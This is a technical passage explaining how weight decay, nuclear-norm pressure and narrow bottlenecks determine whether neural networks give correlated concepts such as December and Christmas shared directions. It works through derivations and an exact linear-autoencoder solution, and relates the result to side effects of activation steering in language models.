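# How regularization affects whether neural networks store concepts with their correlates, and what that means for steering

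## Concepts, correlates, regularizers and steering

Some things tend to appear together in the data that neural networks learn from. Text that mentions December, for example, mentions Christmas more often than other text does, and a language model trained on such text may come to represent both. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers that is associated with such a concept. They can then change what the model writes by pushing those numbers along that direction as it runs, a technique called activation steering. Steering towards December can also shift the model somewhat towards Christmas. A change like this, in a concept or behaviour other than the target, is called a side effect.

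One suspected cause is regularization, the general name for training pressures that keep a network's weights small or its structure simple. For this to be right, regularization would have to determine whether concepts that occur together end up on shared directions, and that sharing would have to cause steering one concept to affect the others. Either claim could be true even if the other is false.

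### Activations and concept directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and successive layers revise that vector, mixing in information from other tokens. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model, each vector has 1,600 entries, so the model's state at one token and one layer is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space.

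A concept, in what follows, is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "is in French" or "mentions December". A correlate of a concept is another concept that occurs together with it more often than chance in the training data. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks write concepts along directions in activation space. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, put it as a sum:

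$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for the input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which concept $j$ is present, and $w_j$ is its concept direction. A sentence about Christmas shopping in December adds both the December and Christmas directions to the sum, while a sentence about a December election adds only the December direction. The pairing of Christmas and December comes from the same paper, in which Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress and rebuild lists of words from Wikipedia passages. The direction for "Christmas" ended up aligned with those for the months it appears with.

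The hypothesis is only partly true. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which all concepts have linear directions, from a weak version, on which some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the months of the year, which lie on a circle in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since success with one concept is little evidence about the next. Results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers used linear probes, which are linear classifiers that test whether a concept can be read from activations. The probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy for black and white stones, but 99% for "my stone" and "your stone".

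A probe measures a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with some vector $r$, called the readout direction, and later layers of the network can do much the same. The readout direction can differ from the direction along which the network writes the concept, and much of what follows depends on this difference. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes the distinction explicit for the last layer of a language model, where each concept has one vector for changing it and another for measuring it.

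A space of $m$ dimensions holds only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. It works because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The drawback is interference, in which one active concept looks like faint traces of others. Interference does little harm when each concept is rare, and a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can remove much of it. Superposition is the main motivation for sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. According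 to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Most work on it has also assumed that concepts occur independently of one another, which is false for correlated concepts such as December and Christmas.

### Steering and the readout rule

In 2016, researchers added smiles to generated faces by shifting image generators' internal variables along a particular direction. Between 2020 and 2022, others applied the idea to language models, using classifiers or gradient descent to find the shift. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) instead computed the shift by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another.

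They run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", record the activations at some layer, and take the difference as the steering vector $v$. Then, while the model writes, they replace the activations $h$ at that layer with $h + a v$, where the number $a$ sets the strength. With a vector for weddings, at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations were about weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Later methods often average the difference over many pairs of texts.

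What steering does to any linearly read concept follows from one line of algebra:

$$r \cdot (h + a v) = r \cdot h + a\,(r \cdot v)$$

Steering along $v$ with strength $a$ changes the network's reading of a concept along $r$ by $a$ times the dot product of $r$ and $v$. If $r \cdot v$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 4, the reading rises by 2, regardless of the text. The reading does not change at any strength if $r \cdot v$ is zero.

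Park and colleagues proved a version of this for the model's actual outputs. When a steering vector has zero dot product with the readout direction of an off-target concept, adding it at any strength does not change the relative probabilities of words that differ only in that concept. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the proof covers only the last layer. Turner and colleagues found steering most effective in the middle layers, and the rule does not cover the many nonlinear steps between those layers and the output.

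### What "entangled" can mean

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls two concept directions entangled when they are not orthogonal, and infers that a change along one must change the other. As an example, he cites a finding that steering a model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests. This common usage conflates three different facts: that two directions overlap, that two concepts have merged, and that steering has side effects.

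The overlap between two concepts is the cosine of the angle between their directions, so orthogonal directions have zero overlap. Suppose a network with two dimensions writes December along $(1, 0)$ and Christmas along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both vectors have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. If the next layer also reads Christmas along $(0.6, 0.8)$, then adding $a$ times the December direction raises the Christmas reading by $0.6a$, and Braun's inference holds. But the next layer could instead read Christmas along $(0, 1.25)$, which gives 1 on the Christmas direction and 0 on the December direction. Adding the December direction then doesn't change the Christmas reading, even though the overlap is still 0.6.

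Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state that cross-talk generally depends on the dot products between readout directions and concept directions, which are not determined by the overlaps among concept directions. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues and of Prieto and colleagues, these dot products equal the overlaps because the same matrix is used for writing and reading. Overlap in those models is therefore interference, at least before the ReLU is applied. In a network that learns its readouts separately, overlap need not be interference.

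If December and Christmas merge, so that both lie on $(1, 0)$, the activations contain only the sum of the two. Every linear readout then returns a multiple of that sum, and no linear probe can tell a December election from a Christmas dinner in July. Partial overlap leaves the concepts distinguishable, but a readout for Christmas that ignores December entirely has to be longer the closer the two directions are. Its length is 1.25 at an overlap of 0.6 and about 7 at 0.99, and it magnifies any noise in the activations by the same factor. Very heavy overlap is therefore close to merging in practice, but moderate overlap is not. In the network of Prieto and colleagues, no month's direction was orthogonal to any other month's, yet a linear decoder still recovered 98% of the variance in which months were present.

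A network can also store two concepts in opposite directions along the same line. Shi and colleagues analyze this case for two independent concepts. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each, however rare they are. A pair of ReLUs, one for each end of the line, explains nearly all of it when the concepts are rare, because it fails only when both are present at once. This arrangement works poorly for December and Christmas, which often occur together.

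Steering can have side effects even when concept directions don't overlap. Suppose a model writes December along $(1, 0)$ and Christmas along $(0, 1)$, but the next layer reads Christmas along $(0.5, 1)$. Steering towards December then also raises the Christmas readout. Training can easily produce such a readout, because December is evidence for Christmas. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men, where a probe for French could count maleness as evidence of French. Even with clean readouts, a model that has learned what people do in December may write about Christmas when steered towards December, because later layers compute what is likely. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists, among the usual theoretical supports for steering, the idea that orthogonal concept directions prevent unintended interference.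 That holds only if the readouts are also clean and nothing downstream reconnects the concepts.

Measured cosines can also change while the model's behavior stays the same. Park and colleagues show that applying an invertible linear map to the vectors on the writing side and undoing it on the reading side leaves every output probability unchanged. In the example above, such a map can send $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1)$ while keeping $(1, 0)$ in place, which reduces the overlap from 0.6 to zero. The map preserves dot products between readouts and steering vectors, provided one also transforms the steering vectors, which is a good reason to trust these dot products over cosines. A low cosine is also weak evidence of separation, since even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space.

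### Weight decay, the nuclear norm and bottleneck width

If the outputs alone don't settle how far two directions overlap, something else in training has to, and regularization is an obvious candidate because it acts on the sizes of the weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Language models mostly train with an optimizer called AdamW, whose update Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give in two steps that combine into one:

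$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat s_t} + \epsilon} - \eta_t \lambda\, \theta_t$$

The weights are $\theta$ and the learning rate is $\eta_t$. The fraction is a running average of the gradient, $\hat m_t$, divided by the square root of a running average of its square, $\hat s_t$, with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. The last term is weight decay, whose strength $\lambda$ is 0.1 in many pretraining runs, which Han and colleagues describe as a kind of default. At a learning rate of 0.0003, decay then shrinks each weight by 0.003% per step, so a weight that received no gradient updates would halve in about 23,000 steps.

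For plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of squared weights. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that the equivalence fails for Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies. Adam divides the whole gradient, including the penalty's part, by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under weight decay. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), momentum alone breaks the equivalence. Theorems about the squared-weight penalty therefore need a further argument before they apply to language models.

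The squared penalty is still useful for intuition. If the network in the two-dimensional example must read both concepts exactly, with no cross-talk, the squared entries of the concept directions and readouts add up to 5.125 when the directions overlap by 0.6 and to 4 when they are orthogonal. Shrinkage therefore favours keeping the concepts apart, but only because the readings must be exact. If they don't have to be exact and one concept predicts the other well, sharing a direction may incur a smaller penalty.

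The nuclear norm of a matrix $W$ is the sum of its singular values $s_i$, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions:

$$\|W\|_* = \sum_i s_i$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and its effective rank is a softer count of the directions it uses to a substantial degree. A nuclear-norm penalty drives small singular values to zero and so pushes the matrix towards low rank. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 and a matrix with singular values 1.41 and 0 both have squared entries that sum to about 2, but their nuclear norms are 2 and 1.41, so the penalty is smaller for the second matrix, which uses a single direction. This matters for ordinary networks because weight decay on two matrices that the network multiplies together acts much like a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, as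 Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) show in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*.

Bottleneck width is a limit built into the architecture. A layer that must pass $n$ concepts through $m$ dimensions computes

$$h = W f, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times n}, \quad m < n$$

where $f$ lists the strengths of the concepts and the columns of $W$ are their directions. The rank of $W$ cannot exceed $m$. Some overlap is then unavoidable, though less than one might guess. By a classical result that Shi and colleagues cite, the Welch bound, the largest overlap among $n$ directions of unit length is at least $\sqrt{(n-m)/(m(n-1))}$. For 10,000 concepts in 1,000 dimensions that comes to 0.03. If December and Christmas overlap by 0.6, lack of room alone doesn't explain it.

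What a network stores also depends on its data. A purely linear network with a bottleneck keeps the combinations of concepts that vary most. Suppose two equally variable concepts have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum then carries 90% of their combined variance, and their difference carries 10%. If the network has only one dimension for the pair, it keeps the sum and drops the difference, so it can no longer distinguish the two concepts. Prieto and colleagues mention this collapse of correlated pairs onto indistinguishable points when discussing earlier toy experiments.

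There are three views of how regularization affects concepts and their correlates in networks that people actually train and steer. Prieto and colleagues represent the view that it merges them. Weight decay and tight bottlenecks favour shared directions for correlated concepts, because the network can then rebuild its input with smaller weights. Supporters of the opposite view, that regularization separates concepts from their correlates, can cite Han and colleagues, who found that stronger weight decay in pretraining encourages linearly separable representations. The third view is that the result depends on which concepts occur together in the training data and on how the steering vector is built. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the contrast texts used to build a steering vector may contaminate it with the target's correlates.

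## What matrix factorization proves about norm and rank pressure

Weight decay depends only on the size of individual weights, but it acts as a penalty on rank wherever a network multiplies two weight matrices with nothing in between. This follows from an identity that gives the smallest weight-decay penalty possible when a matrix is split into two factors. The same algebra gives an exact solution for a small network that stores two correlated concepts, which keeps them separate when weight decay is weak and merges them when it is strong.

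### The cheapest way to split a matrix

Suppose a network applies a matrix $B$ and then a matrix $A$, so that together they compute the product $M = AB$. Many pairs of factors give the same product. Doubling every entry of $A$ and halving every entry of $B$, for instance, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. It does change the penalty on squared weights, which depends on $\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2$. Here $\|A\|_F^2$, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. According to the identity, the smallest possible value of half this sum is the nuclear norm of the product:

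$$\|M\|_* = \min_{AB = M} \tfrac12\left(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2\right)$$

With single numbers in place of matrices, the penalty for writing 6 as $a \times b$ is $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$. It is smallest for $\sqrt6 \times \sqrt6$, where it equals $\tfrac12(6+6) = 6$. The penalty is 6.5 for $2 \times 3$ and 18.5 for $1 \times 6$.

The proof uses the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix as $M = USV^\top$. $S$ is diagonal and holds the singular values $s_i$. The columns of $U$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the columns of $V$.

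One half of the proof is to find a factorization whose penalty equals the nuclear norm. The factors $A = U\sqrt{S}$ and $B = \sqrt{S}\,V^\top$ have product $M$. Since the columns of $U$ have length 1, the squared entries of $A$ add up to $\sum_i s_i$. The squared entries of $B$ have the same sum, so half the combined sum is $\sum_i s_i = \|M\|_*$.

The other half is to show that nothing is cheaper. For any $A$ and $B$ whose product is $M$,

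$$\sum_i s_i = \mathrm{tr}(U^\top A B V) \le \|U^\top A\|_F\,\|BV\|_F \le \|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F \le \tfrac12\left(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2\right)$$

The equality holds because $U^\top M V = S$, and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $S$ is the nuclear norm. The trace of a product of two matrices is a dot product of their entries, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by the product of their Frobenius norms. Multiplying by $U^\top$ or $V$ only projects onto perpendicular directions, which cannot increase a matrix's Frobenius norm. The last step holds because $(\|A\|_F - \|B\|_F)^2$ is never negative.

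Now add a training loss $\ell$ that depends only on the product. For each $M$, the best the network can do is to use the cheapest factors, so

$$\min_{A,B}\ \ell(AB) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2\right) = \min_M\ \ell(M) + \lambda\|M\|_*$$

If the layer between $A$ and $B$ is narrow, the right-hand side ranges only over matrices whose rank fits through it.

The nuclear norm lowers rank because its pressure does not weaken as a singular value shrinks. Cutting a singular value from 0.01 to 0 reduces the penalty as much as cutting another from 1.01 to 1. Under a squared penalty, the first cut would reduce the penalty by 0.0001 and the second by about 0.02, so small singular values would shrink but not reach zero.

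### Local minima, speed and attention layers

The identity compares the best solutions, but gradient descent may stop somewhere else. Kobayashi and colleagues, who trace the inequality to Srebro and Shraibman (2005), proved that local minima match too. A pair $(A, B)$ is a local minimum of the loss with a squared-weight penalty if and only if the factors are balanced, meaning that $A^\top A = BB^\top$, and $AB$ is a local minimum of the nuclear-norm loss among matrices whose rank is at most the hidden layer's width. Splitting the matrix in two therefore neither adds nor removes bad local minima.

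They also showed that the two losses come together long before training ends. In the limit of small learning steps, the imbalance between the factors obeys

$$A^\top A - BB^\top = Q\,e^{-2\lambda t/\tau}$$

where $Q$ is the imbalance at the start, $t$ is training time and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. The training data do not appear in this formula, because the data's gradient changes $A^\top A$ and $BB^\top$ by the same amount and cancels out. Only the decay is left. The gap between the two losses is at most a multiple of the square root of the imbalance, so it also shrinks exponentially, provided the weights stay bounded. For plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0003 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the imbalance would halve about every 11,600 steps.

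Transformers contain such products in every attention head. The product of the key and query matrices determines which earlier tokens the head draws on, and the product of the value and output matrices determines what it copies from them. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, using AdamW, and varied the weight decay in the attention layers alone. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their total. For both products, this fraction fell steadily as weight decay increased, and it was already noticeably lower at the usual strength of 0.1 than with no decay. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

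Attention decay had little effect on how well the models predicted text. With feed-forward decay at 0.1, perplexity (lower is better) fell from 11.72 without attention decay to 11.67 with attention decay at 0.1, then rose to 11.70 at 0.25. Raising feed-forward decay had a larger effect, lowering perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52 with attention decay at 0.1. So some rank pressure in attention seems to help slightly and more starts to hurt, at least at this scale.

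In the released weights of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the factors are mostly balanced, and half the summed squares almost equals the nuclear norm in many heads. Weight decay on those heads was therefore acting as a nuclear-norm penalty by the end of training. Measuring how much rank it removed would require a Llama 2 trained without decay. Balance by itself is also weak evidence of decay, since factors that start near zero are almost balanced from the beginning and small gradient steps keep them that way.

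### Two correlated concepts, solved exactly

A linear autoencoder is the simplest network that can show whether December and Christmas share a direction, which a low-rank attention matrix can't show. It passes its input through a hidden layer and rebuilds it using only linear steps. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) works out the autoencoder's solutions under several penalties.

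Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how strongly a text mentions December and Christmas. Both have mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$ (which in this example is a number, not a readout direction). The encoder $B$ turns the input into hidden activations, so its two columns are the concept directions. The decoder $A$ rebuilds the input, so its two rows are the readout directions. Training minimizes

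$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - ABx\|^2 + L\left(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2\right)$$

where $L$ is the strength of the penalty. There is no factor of one half this time, so by the identity the penalty amounts to $2L$ times the nuclear norm of $M = AB$.

It helps to describe each text by a shared mode, $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$, and a difference mode, $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$. These two quantities are uncorrelated. The shared mode has variance $1 + r$ and the difference mode has variance $1 - r$, and these variances are their strengths. In these coordinates, any off-diagonal entry of $M$ adds to the rebuilding error. It brings no saving on the penalty either, since the nuclear norm is never smaller than the sum of the diagonal entries. The best $M$ is therefore diagonal, and the network treats each mode by itself. For a mode of strength $q$, of which the network keeps a share $p$, the cost is

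$$q\,(1 - p)^2 + 2Lp$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = 1 - L/q$. If $L$ is larger than $q$, the best choice is to drop the mode altogether, so

$$p = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{L}{q}\right)$$

At $r = 0.8$, the shared mode has strength 1.8 and the difference mode has strength 0.2. A penalty of $L = 0.1$ keeps 94.4% of the shared mode but only 50% of the difference mode.

To get from these shares to the overlap, one more fact is needed. Kunin and colleagues proved that at every solution with $L > 0$ the decoder is the transpose of the encoder. The network then reads each concept along the same direction on which it writes it, and the entries of $M$ are the dot products between concept directions. Converting back from modes to concepts, each concept direction has squared length $(p_{+} + p_{-})/2$, and the dot product of the two is $(p_{+} - p_{-})/2$, where $p_{+}$ belongs to the shared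 mode and $p_{-}$ to the difference mode. Hence

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{p_{+} - p_{-}}{p_{+} + p_{-}} = \frac{rL}{1 - r^2 - L} \qquad \text{for } L < 1 - r$$

The table gives the result at $r = 0.8$. For comparison, the last column shows how much of the difference mode remains when the penalty is on the squared entries of $M$ itself.

| Penalty $L$ | Shared mode kept | Difference mode kept | Overlap | Difference mode kept, squared penalty on $M$ |
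|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.994 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.972 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.944 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 0.917 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.889 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

At $L = 0.1$, adding the December direction to the hidden activations raises the December reading by 0.72 and the Christmas reading by 0.22. This steering side effect comes entirely from regularization. At $L = 0.2$, the difference mode disappears and the concepts merge.

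If the concepts are uncorrelated, both modes have strength 1 and the network keeps the same share of each. The numerator $p_{+} - p_{-}$ is zero, so the overlap is zero for every $L$ below 1. At $L = 1$ both concepts vanish. Weight decay in this network amplifies a correlation already in the data, but it can't create overlap between uncorrelated concepts.

At the top of the table, the overlap approaches zero as $L$ does, even though the concepts correlate at 0.8. With $L$ at exactly zero, the overlap could be almost anything, since the decoder can undo any invertible map. Kunin and colleagues point out that among pairs of matrices that undo each other, orthogonal ones, which keep perpendicular directions perpendicular, have the lowest penalty. So a weak penalty separates the concepts, and only a penalty comparable to the strength of the difference mode merges them. The same formula can support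 either view of regularization, so their supporters in effect disagree about how large $L$ is relative to $1 - r$.

Both effects depend on the penalty applying to the two factors. If it applies to the squared entries of the product instead, the loss for a mode is $q(1-p)^2 + Lp^2$, and the share kept is $q/(q + L)$, which shrinks as $L$ grows but never reaches zero. In the output, the ratio of the false Christmas reading to the true December reading is $rL/(1 - r^2 + L)$, which rises towards $r$ as $L$ grows. At a correlation of 0.8, this ratio stays below 0.8, so the concepts would remain distinguishable in principle even under a very large penalty.

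A hidden layer with only one dimension merges the pair at any positive correlation, even without weight decay. At $r = 0.1$, the network merges them even though dropping the difference mode loses 45% of the total variance. In a network with two hidden dimensions, weight decay would have to reach $L = 0.9$ to merge the pair at the same correlation.

These solutions describe the end of training, which a network may take a long time to reach. A weak penalty corrects the imbalance between encoder and decoder slowly, so the resulting separation is also slow. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) studied a related delay in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*. They penalized each hidden dimension by a different amount, which in theory makes each dimension hold one mode. In practice, gradient descent lowered the rebuilding error quickly, but the hidden layer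 then rotated into place slowly while the loss stayed nearly constant. The problem grew with the width of the layer. Two networks with nearly the same loss can therefore differ a good deal in how they arrange their concepts.

### Low rank without any penalty

Gradient descent can produce low-rank solutions even when $L$ is zero. Researchers call this an implicit bias because it comes from the training procedure rather than a term in the loss. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) tried to recover a symmetric 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 measurements, far fewer than its 1,275 independent entries. They wrote the unknown matrix as $UU^\top$, with $U$ large enough to allow any rank. Infinitely many such matrices fit the measurements perfectly, but when gradient descent started near zero and took small steps, it came close to the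 true matrix, and the nuclear norm of its solution was close to the smallest possible.

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent always finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm as the step size and starting point approach zero. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning they share eigenvectors. In that case, each part of the solution grows exponentially at its own rate. The solution starts near zero and has to grow by an enormous factor to fit the data, so the fastest-growing parts dominate the result.

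Further experiments went against the conjecture. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, filled in the missing entries of 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many observed entries, gradient descent and nuclear-norm minimization agreed. With few, gradient descent found solutions of lower effective rank and *higher* nuclear norm, and more so when the network multiplied three matrices instead of two. Arora and colleagues explained the role of depth with an equation for the singular values of the product of $N$ matrices:

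$$\dot s_i = N\, s_i^{\,2 - 2/N} \times (\text{pull of the data on } s_i)$$

With a single matrix the exponent is zero, so a singular value's speed depends only on the data. With two matrices the speed is proportional to the singular value, and with three it is proportional to its $4/3$ power. Small singular values therefore barely change while large ones grow quickly, and this difference increases with depth.

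Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case that rules out every norm at once. A network has to complete the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} w & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

in which the data fix three entries and leave $w$ open. The nuclear norm is smallest at $w = 0$, where both singular values are 1. At $w = 10$ the nuclear norm is 10.2, but one singular value is about 10.1 and the other about 0.1, so the effective rank has dropped from 2 to 1.06. Every perfect solution has determinant $-1$. Razin and Cohen proved that the determinant of the network's product never changes sign during training, in the limit of small steps and with balanced factors at the start. If it starts out positive, which happens half the time with ordinary random starting weights, the network can only approach a perfect fit by sending $w$ to infinity.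 Every norm then grows without limit while the effective rank falls towards 1.

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) describes a 4-by-4 completion problem that avoids a possible objection to that example, that it depends on something going to infinity. The smallest nuclear norm is 400, at a solution of rank 2, but gradient descent from an infinitesimal start goes to a solution of rank 1 whose nuclear norm is 20,002. The conjecture is therefore false as Gunasekar and colleagues stated it. The account that replaces it is greedy learning, in which the network builds up its solution from low rank.

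The result about explicit weight decay still holds, because the identity is true for every matrix and a penalty on the network's weights would raise the loss when $w$ is large. The objection applies only to gradient descent without any penalty.

### Strong modes come first

In the two-concept autoencoder, the data determine $M$ completely when $r$ is below 1, so without a penalty the implicit bias can affect only the order in which the network learns. That order matters for correlated concepts. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) solved the learning dynamics of a linear network with one hidden layer, trained to associate items with their properties. The network learns modes that explain more of the data sooner, and it learns each one in a fairly sudden step after a long plateau. A network without a hidden layer learns essentially all the modes at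 the same time in that setting.

For December and Christmas, with balanced factors and no decay, Arora and colleagues' equation becomes

$$\dot p = 4q\,p\,(1 - p)$$

which gives an S-shaped curve. The time a mode needs is inversely proportional to its strength $q$, so at $r = 0.8$ the network learns the shared mode nine times sooner than the difference mode. Suppose both start at 0.001. By the time the network has learned 99% of the shared mode, it has learned 0.4% of the difference mode, and the overlap is 0.99. Anyone who stopped training at that point would find the two concepts practically merged, with no weight decay anywhere. Later the difference mode arrives and the concepts separate.

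A single matrix trained from zero on the same data would have learned 40% of the difference mode by the time it learned 99% of the shared mode. So most of the delay comes from multiplying two matrices, which also causes the rank penalty. Weight decay lengthens the delay further because each mode's early growth rate is proportional to $q - L$. At $L = 0.1$, the shared mode initially grows 17 times as fast as the difference mode, compared with nine times as fast without weight decay.

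If two concepts never occur apart in the training data, the difference mode has strength zero and never grows. The implicit bias then leaves them merged, however long training continues on the same data.

### From squared error to next-token prediction

Language models predict the next token rather than reconstruct their input, so the theory for them is different. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models text as the product of hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some concepts (royalty) and leaves others open (gender), and the next token reveals them all.

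Part of the model's task is then a classification problem. When the context indicates that a concept is present, every token without it should get a probability near zero. This requires the context's vector to have a large dot product with the difference between the vector for a token with the concept and the vector for a token without it. For a simplified version of this subproblem, Jiang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, even without weight decay, makes all those differences for one concept point in the same direction, whatever the other concepts are. For example, "king" minus "queen" ends up parallel to "man" minus "woman".

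The theory also implies that two concepts have orthogonal directions if no chain of dependencies connects them, the model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly, and it uses matching directions for contexts and tokens. In simulations with enough dimensions, even dependent concepts had nearly orthogonal directions. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happens because dot products within a concept have to be very large while those between concepts often have to stay small, which drives the cosines between concepts towards zero.

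This supports the idea that prediction itself separates concepts, but the simulated correlations were mild. The simulations drew every conditional probability from between 0.3 and 0.7, which caps the correlation between any two concepts at 0.4. December and Christmas could easily exceed that. The result also depended on the choice of contexts. When every context fixed the first two of three concepts and left the third open, the direction of the second concept changed depending on whether the first was present. Jiang and colleagues found that different concepts in Llama 2 were almost orthogonal in the vectors the model uses to score tokens, though context and token directions only partly matched.

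*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) extends the study of singular values from linear networks to practical ones, tracking them through the training of image classifiers, image generators, speech recognizers and language models. Yunis connects the singular values' behaviour to regularization, memorization and grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. The thesis also uses this perspective to overcome spurious correlations in simple settings.

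### Where a transformer departs from the theory

The exact identity covers only matrices that a network multiplies directly. This includes those in attention heads but not the two matrices of a feed-forward layer, which have a nonlinear step between them. Researchers also steer a vector that many attention heads and feed-forward layers write to and read from, rather than the hidden layer of a single product. Low rank in one head therefore limits what that head can carry but doesn't merge two concepts for the whole model. Even a small nonlinear network, such as Prieto and colleagues' ReLU bag-of-words autoencoder, can separate concepts that a linear one would confuse.

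The optimizer is another problem. Kobayashi and colleagues show that if AdamW converged completely and the weights were small, its solutions would match those of a squared penalty with a strength of about $\epsilon\lambda$, where $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant in its denominator. With their settings that is roughly a billionth, which would be far too weak to merge anything. Real training doesn't converge like this, because gradients from small batches of text stay noisy. Setting AdamW's average update to zero under noisy gradients gives an effective penalty of about $\lambda$ times the typical gradient size for each weight. This penalty varies across the network and over the course of training, so a decay setting of 0.1 can't be substituted for $L = 0.1$ in the example. The drop in attention rank is good evidence that the effective penalty is not negligible, but we can't calculate the overlap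 between two concepts from it.

The theory of implicit bias also depends on conditions such as tiny step sizes and balanced factors that start near zero. Arora and colleagues found that a product of two matrices might tend toward low rank as strongly as a product of three, but only if the starting weights are far smaller than usual.

Perhaps the most important gap concerns what determines the strength of each mode. In the autoencoder, strength is variance, because every error counts the same. In a language model, a rare difference can matter a great deal for predicting the next token. For example, a text about a December election and one about Christmas dinner continue very differently. Suppose errors in the difference mode count five times as much as errors in the shared mode. At $r = 0.8$, the difference mode's strength then rises from 0.2 to 1. A penalty of $L = 0.2$, which merged the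 concepts when all errors counted equally, now keeps 80% of the difference mode, and the concepts' overlap is 0.05.

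## The case that weight decay and narrow bottlenecks merge correlated concepts

The two-concept autoencoder, which was linear, put December and Christmas on a single direction when it had either a strong penalty or a one-dimensional hidden layer. A network with ReLUs can also let directions overlap slightly and clip the resulting noise, so merging is less necessary. Supporting the merging view therefore requires evidence that networks with ReLUs still put correlated concepts on shared directions, and that this also happens with concepts from real text. Most of that evidence comes from Prieto and colleagues.

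### Ten thousand words in a narrow layer

They start with WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and take the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other very common words. Each of the about 1.6 million training examples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records each word as a one if it occurs anywhere in the passage and a zero if it doesn't. The examples preserve which words occur together but discard word order and grammar.

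The autoencoder compresses each example into $m$ dimensions, and column $w_i$ of its encoder matrix $W$ is the concept direction for word $i$. The decoder reuses the same matrix, adds a bias $b_i$ for each word and applies a ReLU. The rebuilt value of word $i$ is then

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\|w_i\|^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big)$$

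where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. The signal comes from the word itself and the interference comes from every other word in the passage.

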